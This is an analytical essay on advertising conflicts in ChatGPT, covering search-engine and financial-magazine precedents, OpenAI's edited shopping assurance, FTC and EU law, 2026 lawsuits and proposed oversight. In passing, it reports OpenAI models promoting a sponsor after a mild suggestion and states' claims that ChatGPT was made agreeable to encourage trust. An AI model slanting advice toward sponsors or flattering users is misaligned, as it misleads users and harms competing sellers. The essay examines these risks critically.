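Google's founders described this conflict while Google was still a Stanford research project. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

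In their own prototype, for example, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies.

Brin and Page also distinguished between open and hidden bias. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top places in its results. This caused an uproar, and OpenText ceased to be viable. But Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate "less blatant" bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and their competitors slightly lower. Bias of this kind poses the same problem as the one-point shift in the table above.

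They also noticed that a major search engine didn't return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to its name. A better search engine would have made that ad unnecessary, so the search company had a reason not to improve its results.

Google went on to fund itself with ads. The journalist John Battelle (2007) returned to the 1998 warning in *For What It's Worth*. He did so because of a dispute over "tips", which Google used to promote its own products, and because he saw more and more ads among the results. Nearly twenty years later, Thompson complained that he has to buy ads on his own name because another advertiser would otherwise take the space. His position is much like the airline's. Collison offered the usual defense that Google cares a great deal about the quality of its results and ranks the ads by relevance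 too.

The commercial pressure that Battelle and Thompson describe changed what surrounded Google's ordinary results, and users put up with the changes. Neither writer complains that Google sold places in the results themselves, as OpenText had. If ChatGPT follows the same course, OpenAI could keep its promise about answers while adding more ads, promoting more of its own products and giving sellers reasons to pay for attention they would otherwise get for free.

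The comparison is strongest on detection. Brin and Page wrote that even experts find it hard to evaluate a search engine, and the same is true of a chatbot. A good answer can also cost OpenAI advertising income, just as good results could cost a search engine. If ChatGPT tells the freelance programmer which coding assistant suits her, she has little reason to click on an ad for another.

Chatbots differ from search engines in ways that make a bias more harmful. A search page lists several results, so a user can skip one that looks wrong, but a chatbot may recommend a single product and explain why it is best. A search engine's ranking bonus for friendly companies would be written into its software, whereas a language model can learn an unwritten preference in training. In OpenAI's favor, the company also sells subscriptions and enterprise contracts, while the search companies that Brin and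 Page described relied mainly on advertisers.

### The precedent of financial magazines

Newspapers and magazines have long promised to keep advertisers out of their editorial decisions, and economists have tested whether they keep that promise. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied recommendations of mutual funds, which pool and invest many people's savings. They chose funds because researchers can measure a fund's quality fairly objectively.

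The study covers three personal finance magazines and two newspapers from 1997 to 2002. Before any adjustments, a fund from a company that advertised heavily in Money magazine was more than twice as likely to make the magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds as a fund from a company that didn't advertise there. Better companies might advertise more, so Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for past returns, fees, independent ratings, size and total ad spending. They then estimated how many recommendations would have been different without the influence of ads in the same publication.

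| Publication | Share of its ad revenue from fund companies | Link between ads and favorable mentions | Recommendations that would have been different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiplinger's | 28% | Yes | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes | 22% |
| Money | 15% | Yes | 8–9% |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | None found | – |
| New York Times | 1.1% | None found | – |

Reuter and Zitzewitz couldn't assign ads at random, so they couldn't rule out that advertisers' funds suited the magazines' readers in some way their data missed. They thought bias was the most likely explanation because the result survived several checks, including one on companies that had just started to advertise. The newspapers are an imperfect comparison, since the Wall Street Journal column in the study reported news about funds and seldom recommended any.

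The bias seems to have cost readers very little, because the funds that lost their place to advertisers' funds would have performed about as well. With so many similar funds to choose from, a magazine could favor an advertiser in a near tie without giving noticeably worse advice. Readers were also unlikely to notice the bias. Even with about 500 recommendations each from Money and Kiplinger's, the researchers could estimate the funds' relative performance only to within a standard error of about one percentage point a year.

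For ChatGPT, the most obvious parallel is a recommendation among similar products. If two coding assistants are about equally good and the model always names the advertiser's first, the programmer loses almost nothing, but the seller of the other one may lose a lot of business. Neither the programmer nor that seller is likely to find out that advertising influenced the recommendation.

The newspapers' results are encouraging for OpenAI, since they suggest that a publication can resist advertisers it doesn't depend on. OpenAI's advertising income is still small next to the loss that its internal documents reportedly projected. But each percentage in the table is the share of advertising revenue that comes from one industry. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be the share from, say, software companies, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

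Sincere denials aren't strong evidence either. In 1996 editors at all three magazines stated in print that advertisers had no influence on their content, and they may have believed it. A former reporter at one of them told the researchers that reporters screened funds with a database, then chose among them partly by which companies had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers visiting the office often made a point of meeting reporters. OpenAI could make a similar mistake if it gave the chat model product information that only advertisers supply.

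Refusing ads does not guarantee good advice. Consumer Reports, an American magazine that accepts no advertising, recommended domestic stock funds that returned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk. An assistant without ads, such as Claude, can also give poor recommendations for reasons unrelated to money.

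In some respects OpenAI's separation is stronger than a newsroom's. Reporters can see who advertises in their own magazine, while the chat model can't see the ads by default and has no contact with advertisers. But reporters have professional ethics, and Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that many accept lower pay because they value serving the public. Some would refuse an order to favor a sponsor, or resign over it, whereas the OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues tested often promoted a sponsor after a mild suggestion.

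The magazines also printed the same recommendations for every reader, so two economists could collect years of them from back issues. ChatGPT gives its recommendations in private conversations, so an outsider who wants a comparable record has to start collecting them before any bias begins.

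## Who outside OpenAI can check or enforce its promises?

Outsiders can track OpenAI's written rules much more easily than ChatGPT's private answers. OpenAI archives every version of the Model Spec since 12 February 2025 in a public repository. The archive starts with the second edition, so it omits the May 2024 draft, which listed reflecting well on OpenAI as an objective. The repository also contains a sample of test prompts that outsiders can try on the models.

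In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI argued that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This constraint is weak, because OpenAI can rewrite any clause without anyone's permission and no longer writes a blog post for every update. It also lists "revisability" among its three criteria for a successful Spec. The archive still makes it hard to weaken a rule secretly, but only if someone outside the company checks it.

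### A promise that disappeared

In November 2026, someone checked a page outside the Spec, OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. OpenAI used to promise there that ChatGPT selected products independently and that the results were "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". OpenAI now writes only that "Product results are not ads", then describes how ChatGPT selects products and merchants.

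Juozas Kaziukėnas pointed out the change on X, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships*, which compared the live page with an archived copy. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* noted that OpenAI hadn't announced the edit and offered the "cynical take" that the company was making room for marketing partnerships to affect recommendations.

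The deletion doesn't show that any partner now gets better treatment, and it may have an innocent explanation. Both versions of the page describe how data from merchants on Shopify, an e-commerce platform, reaches ChatGPT and helps their products appear "more accurately and completely". A careful lawyer might have decided that this counted as a partnership influencing the results, even if nobody had paid for a better position. But OpenAI removed the whole assurance, when it could have solved that problem by promising that no payment affects the results.

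Anyone who wants to follow promises like this one has to save copies of OpenAI's help pages and its advertising rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the advertising rules had changed four times since March.

### What outsiders can test

OpenAI keeps its training data, reward signals and most of its system messages private. It sometimes announces a change without publishing the text, as it did in January 2026 when it updated a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

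The public learns of other changes late. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on two settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced a third setting, Extended, so people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and disclosed the mistake. Shorter reasoning also saves OpenAI computing power, and nobody outside the company could have judged how much that influenced the deliberate reductions.

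The table shows how far an outsider can test OpenAI's main commercial promises.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads carry a label and stay separate from answers | Nearly everything, using screenshots | Little of importance |
| Users always have a way to avoid ads | Current plans and settings | Future prices and limits |
| ChatGPT doesn't push paid plans | Its advice to users with different needs | Whether training rewarded sales |
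| Ads don't influence answers | Large differences between accounts with and without ads | Very small differences, and the reasons for any bias |
| OpenAI never uses system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity | Suspicious patterns in answers | The messages and the intentions behind them |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers | What advertisers report receiving | How data moves inside OpenAI |
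| OpenAI optimises answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent | Very little | Reward signals, and why OpenAI chose one model over another |

Outsiders have the best evidence on whether ChatGPT's ads are labelled. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, includes screenshots from May 2026 that show labelled ads outside ChatGPT's answer. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Outsiders can therefore study ChatGPT's ads at scale, but data on who sees an ad doesn't show whether the ad changes the answer above it.

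A researcher who tried to answer the second question by comparing pairs of accounts could violate OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid automated extraction of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI could close the accounts during the audit.

### When a broken promise is illegal in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can order a company to hand over internal documents, so it could see records that an outside researcher can't. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

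The closest precedent I know of is a small FTC case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payments from the companies it ranked. The FTC alleged that it sold higher positions, and in 2020 its operators agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. If OpenAI sold places in ChatGPT's recommendations while promising that ads don't influence answers, the FTC could bring much the same complaint.

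The FTC's penalty for a first offence is often modest. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers through the courts, and it can usually seek civil penalties only when a company violates an existing order or a specific rule. Facebook, for example, settled FTC privacy charges in 2012 by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over FTC allegations that it had broken that order. A first case against OpenAI over biased answers would probably also end in an order, which would make a second offence expensive but do less to deter the first.

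The wording of OpenAI's promise matters a lot in such a case. "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" is a flat statement about how a product works today, so it is either true or false, and people plausibly rely on it when they ask what to buy. OpenAI might argue that a bias from training on advertising data isn't an influence of "ads", but the question would be how a reasonable user understands the sentence, and I doubt many users would draw that distinction.

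The Spec's rule against upselling is much harder to enforce. OpenAI says openly that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a user who gets one pushy answer can't easily claim that the company misled them. A regulator would have a better case if OpenAI knew that ChatGPT routinely upsold people and kept the rule in place to reassure them.

Some of the Spec's promises are about OpenAI's own conduct, such as the pledge never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The company can't blame a breach of that pledge on imperfect training, but a regulator would have to prove intent, and few consumers have read the Spec. The promise to put trust and user experience over revenue is vaguer. A court might treat it as puffery, the legal term for boasts too general for a reasonable person to rely on.

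OpenAI can also withdraw a promise. That wouldn't excuse a lie it told while the promise was in force, but OpenAI would be free to behave differently from then on if it told users about the change. The FTC has been stricter about personal data, treating it as unfair for a company to apply a weaker privacy policy to information it collected under a stronger one. That principle can protect old chats, but not recommendations ChatGPT hasn't made yet.

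### Labels and paid rankings

Advertising law mostly requires companies to disclose payment. In a 2013 letter, FTC staff told search engine companies that they should clearly distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and that the same principle would apply as search moved to new formats. A voice assistant, for example, should disclose a paid result out loud. An FTC lawyer wrote in a 2023 blog post that people should know when a generative AI product steers them towards a seller because of a commercial relationship. Both documents are guidance without the force of law, though the FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act against a disguised ad.

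ChatGPT's ordinary ads seem to meet this standard. The disclosure rules are less strict than OpenAI's promise, because they let a company sell recommendations if it labels them properly. The law would allow ChatGPT to put a sponsor's running shoe first under a clear "Sponsored" label, but OpenAI's promise of answer independence would not. If OpenAI gave up that promise, users would still have the label, but the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives little reason to think labels protect people well.

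### European law

EU consumer law is more specific about rankings. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires a company that answers a consumer's search query to clearly disclose ads and payments for a higher position. EU rules also generally require companies that rank sellers' products to explain the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance. When authorities in several countries pursue a violation together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

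These rules became more relevant to ChatGPT in August 2026, when its ads were about to reach European users, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). On its shopping page, OpenAI lists factors such as price, availability and quality, but explains their relative importance only loosely, with the example that price matters more if the user gives a budget.

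The rules are also written for cases where someone has searched for something. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* describes a product that OpenAI launched in the European Economic Area in December. A dot can suggest things without being asked and, in the United States, buy them. OpenAI told Digiday that a dot might consider price, availability and reviews, but didn't disclose how much weight each gets. If a dot recommends a raincoat because of the weather forecast, a rule about answers to search queries may not cover that recommendation.

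The Digital Services Act places heavier duties on search engines and platforms that the European Commission designates as very large, a label that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and that autumn the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate it. A designated service must assess the risks it creates, pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public archive of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The audits test compliance with the Act, and answer independence is a voluntary promise, so an auditor would examine it only as part of a wider risk, such as harm to consumers.

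The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a slightly biased recommendation for an ordinary household product such as a kettle.

Competition law covers a different case, in which ChatGPT favors OpenAI's own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own comparison shopping service prominently in search results and demoting rivals. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results. The Commission's evidence included internal documents and about 1.7 billion search queries, far more than any outside researcher could collect. Google appealed, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the investigation began.

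If ChatGPT told the freelance programmer and millions of others to choose Codex over better tools, OpenAI's competitors could cite the Google case. But the Commission would first have to show that OpenAI dominates a market and that its conduct could harm competition there. Dominance is harder to prove because people can switch chatbots easily. The precedent also doesn't cover favoring advertisers, such as a hotel chain, because their services aren't OpenAI's own. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing without requiring proof of dominance, but it applies only to companies the Commission has named as gatekeepers. OpenAI wasn't among those it named in 2023 and 2024.

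### What officials have done in 2026

The first official response to ChatGPT's ads came on 22 January, six days after OpenAI announced them. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, published letters asking the heads of OpenAI and six other technology companies how they would protect users from manipulation if they put ads in their chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He listed OpenAI's promises, including the one about answers, and called them "important safeguards".

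Punto Informatico's *Pubblicità ingannevole in ChatGPT?* reports that the senator requested answers by 12 February and asked whether OpenAI had made commercial deals to show products in conversations. That was a good question, since a deal to show products needn't involve an ad. Neither side appears to have published a reply from OpenAI. A single senator can't compel a company to answer, so such a letter mainly puts the question on record.

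State attorneys general have more power. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a multistate investigation. It asked for information on subjects including advertising, user engagement and retention, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. This is the official step closest to obtaining the evidence missing from the GPT-4o episode, because retention records might show how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when it chooses a model. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the states.

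The lawsuits so far concern safety. On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safe ChatGPT is. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and that some of the relief they seek would make the company give up profits it earned from young users who came to harm. Arizona argues that commercial priorities have overshadowed safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has ruled on these claims. If the states win, they will have established that a chatbot's engaging manner can be part of a consumer protection case, which would matter for commercial bias too.

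State cases could also cost OpenAI far more than a first FTC order. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. California sued OpenAI in November over its loss of control of AI agents and is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). If a court applied that rate to a false promise about ads and counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled users, OpenAI would owe $250 million.

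The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it subpoenaed documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Promises about advertising might count as marketing material, but Engadget's account doesn't suggest that the agency is looking at them.

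Legislators have also concentrated on children and emotional attachment. The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025, would keep minors from using AI companions. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, but legislators had removed a provision against features that encourage excessive use. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers.

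### OpenAI's directors and its foundation

Because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. Those people include ChatGPT's users, but users can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, as PYMNTS reports it is preparing to do, shares worth $2 million would be enough.

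Even then, the case would be hard to win. The directors meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. They could defend a small bias towards advertisers by arguing that the income pays for free access. If OpenAI were a listed company, had lied about its advertising, and its share price fell when the truth came out, investors would have a stronger claim under securities law. That claim would compensate investors but not the people who got bad advice.

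The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so it can insist on answer independence. But its stake in the company, about a quarter after the October 2025 reorganisation, gives it a conflict of interest, because its ability to fund charitable work grows with OpenAI's value. The Foundation and the corporation also had almost the same directors at the time, so directors who approved an advertising plan on the corporation's board would have been reviewing their own decision on the Foundation's.

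The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, secured commitments before allowing the reorganisation. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

These commitments could cover the worst effects of engagement. For instance, the committee could have treated the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as a safety problem. They would cover payday loan recommendations only if somebody persuaded the committee that bad financial advice was a safety issue. They almost certainly wouldn't cover a model that quietly favored Codex or an advertiser's running shoes.

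### Proposals for stronger checks

An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could answer questions that testing ChatGPT's answers can't, such as whether advertising results enter the training data, what the system messages contain, and how the models OpenAI released differ from those it rejected. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them, so a regulator could choose the auditor and charge OpenAI for the work. OpenAI also updates its models so often that a yearly report would mostly describe models people no longer use. I think an audit of how OpenAI makes decisions about training data, system messages and model releases would stay useful for longer than an audit of any one model.

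Access for outside researchers would cost less. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. For advertising, OpenAI could add a tool that lets approved researchers send the same question with and without ads. The main objection is that sellers would also want access, to learn what changes a chatbot's recommendations. AdExchanger describes a "massive demand" among sellers for ways to influence how chatbots present their products. Applicants would therefore need vetting, and if OpenAI did the vetting itself, it could keep out its critics.

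A legal duty of loyalty would go further by requiring OpenAI to put users' interests ahead of its own when it advises them. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued for treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz has introduced several times since 2018, would impose a duty of loyalty in how companies use personal data. American investment advisers already have a broader duty. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that they must reveal any conflict that might bias their advice "consciously or unconsciously". That wording would also fit a bias a model picked up in training.

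In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection to a legal duty of loyalty to users. They argued that a company that depends on advertising income can't be loyal to users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a vague duty might make such a business look respectable without changing it. OpenAI earns most of its income from other sources, so its conflict is milder than that of Facebook, their main example. Courts would still have to decide what loyalty requires when a user asks which of two similar laptops to buy.

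The case for a duty of loyalty is strongest for dots. Under agency law, a person who spends someone else's money on their behalf normally owes them loyalty, and it would be odd if a company could avoid that duty by having software do the shopping. OpenAI told Digiday that it was concentrating on the product before considering ads, so ads in dots remain possible. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson suggested a lighter rule requiring OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any ad shown to an agent, but a person who has handed over the shopping may never read the disclosure.

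Users could also get a say in the rules, for example through the board with binding powers that Zoë Hitzig proposed. It would be hard to find people who will represent hundreds of millions of users and know enough to challenge the company. In Facebook's last user vote, in 2012, about 88% of participants opposed the plan to abolish voting, but fewer than 700,000 people took part. The result would have been binding only if 30% of users, or about 300 million people, had voted, so Facebook abolished voting anyway. A small panel could avoid the turnout problem, but OpenAI would have to let someone else choose its members and accept decisions that cost it money.
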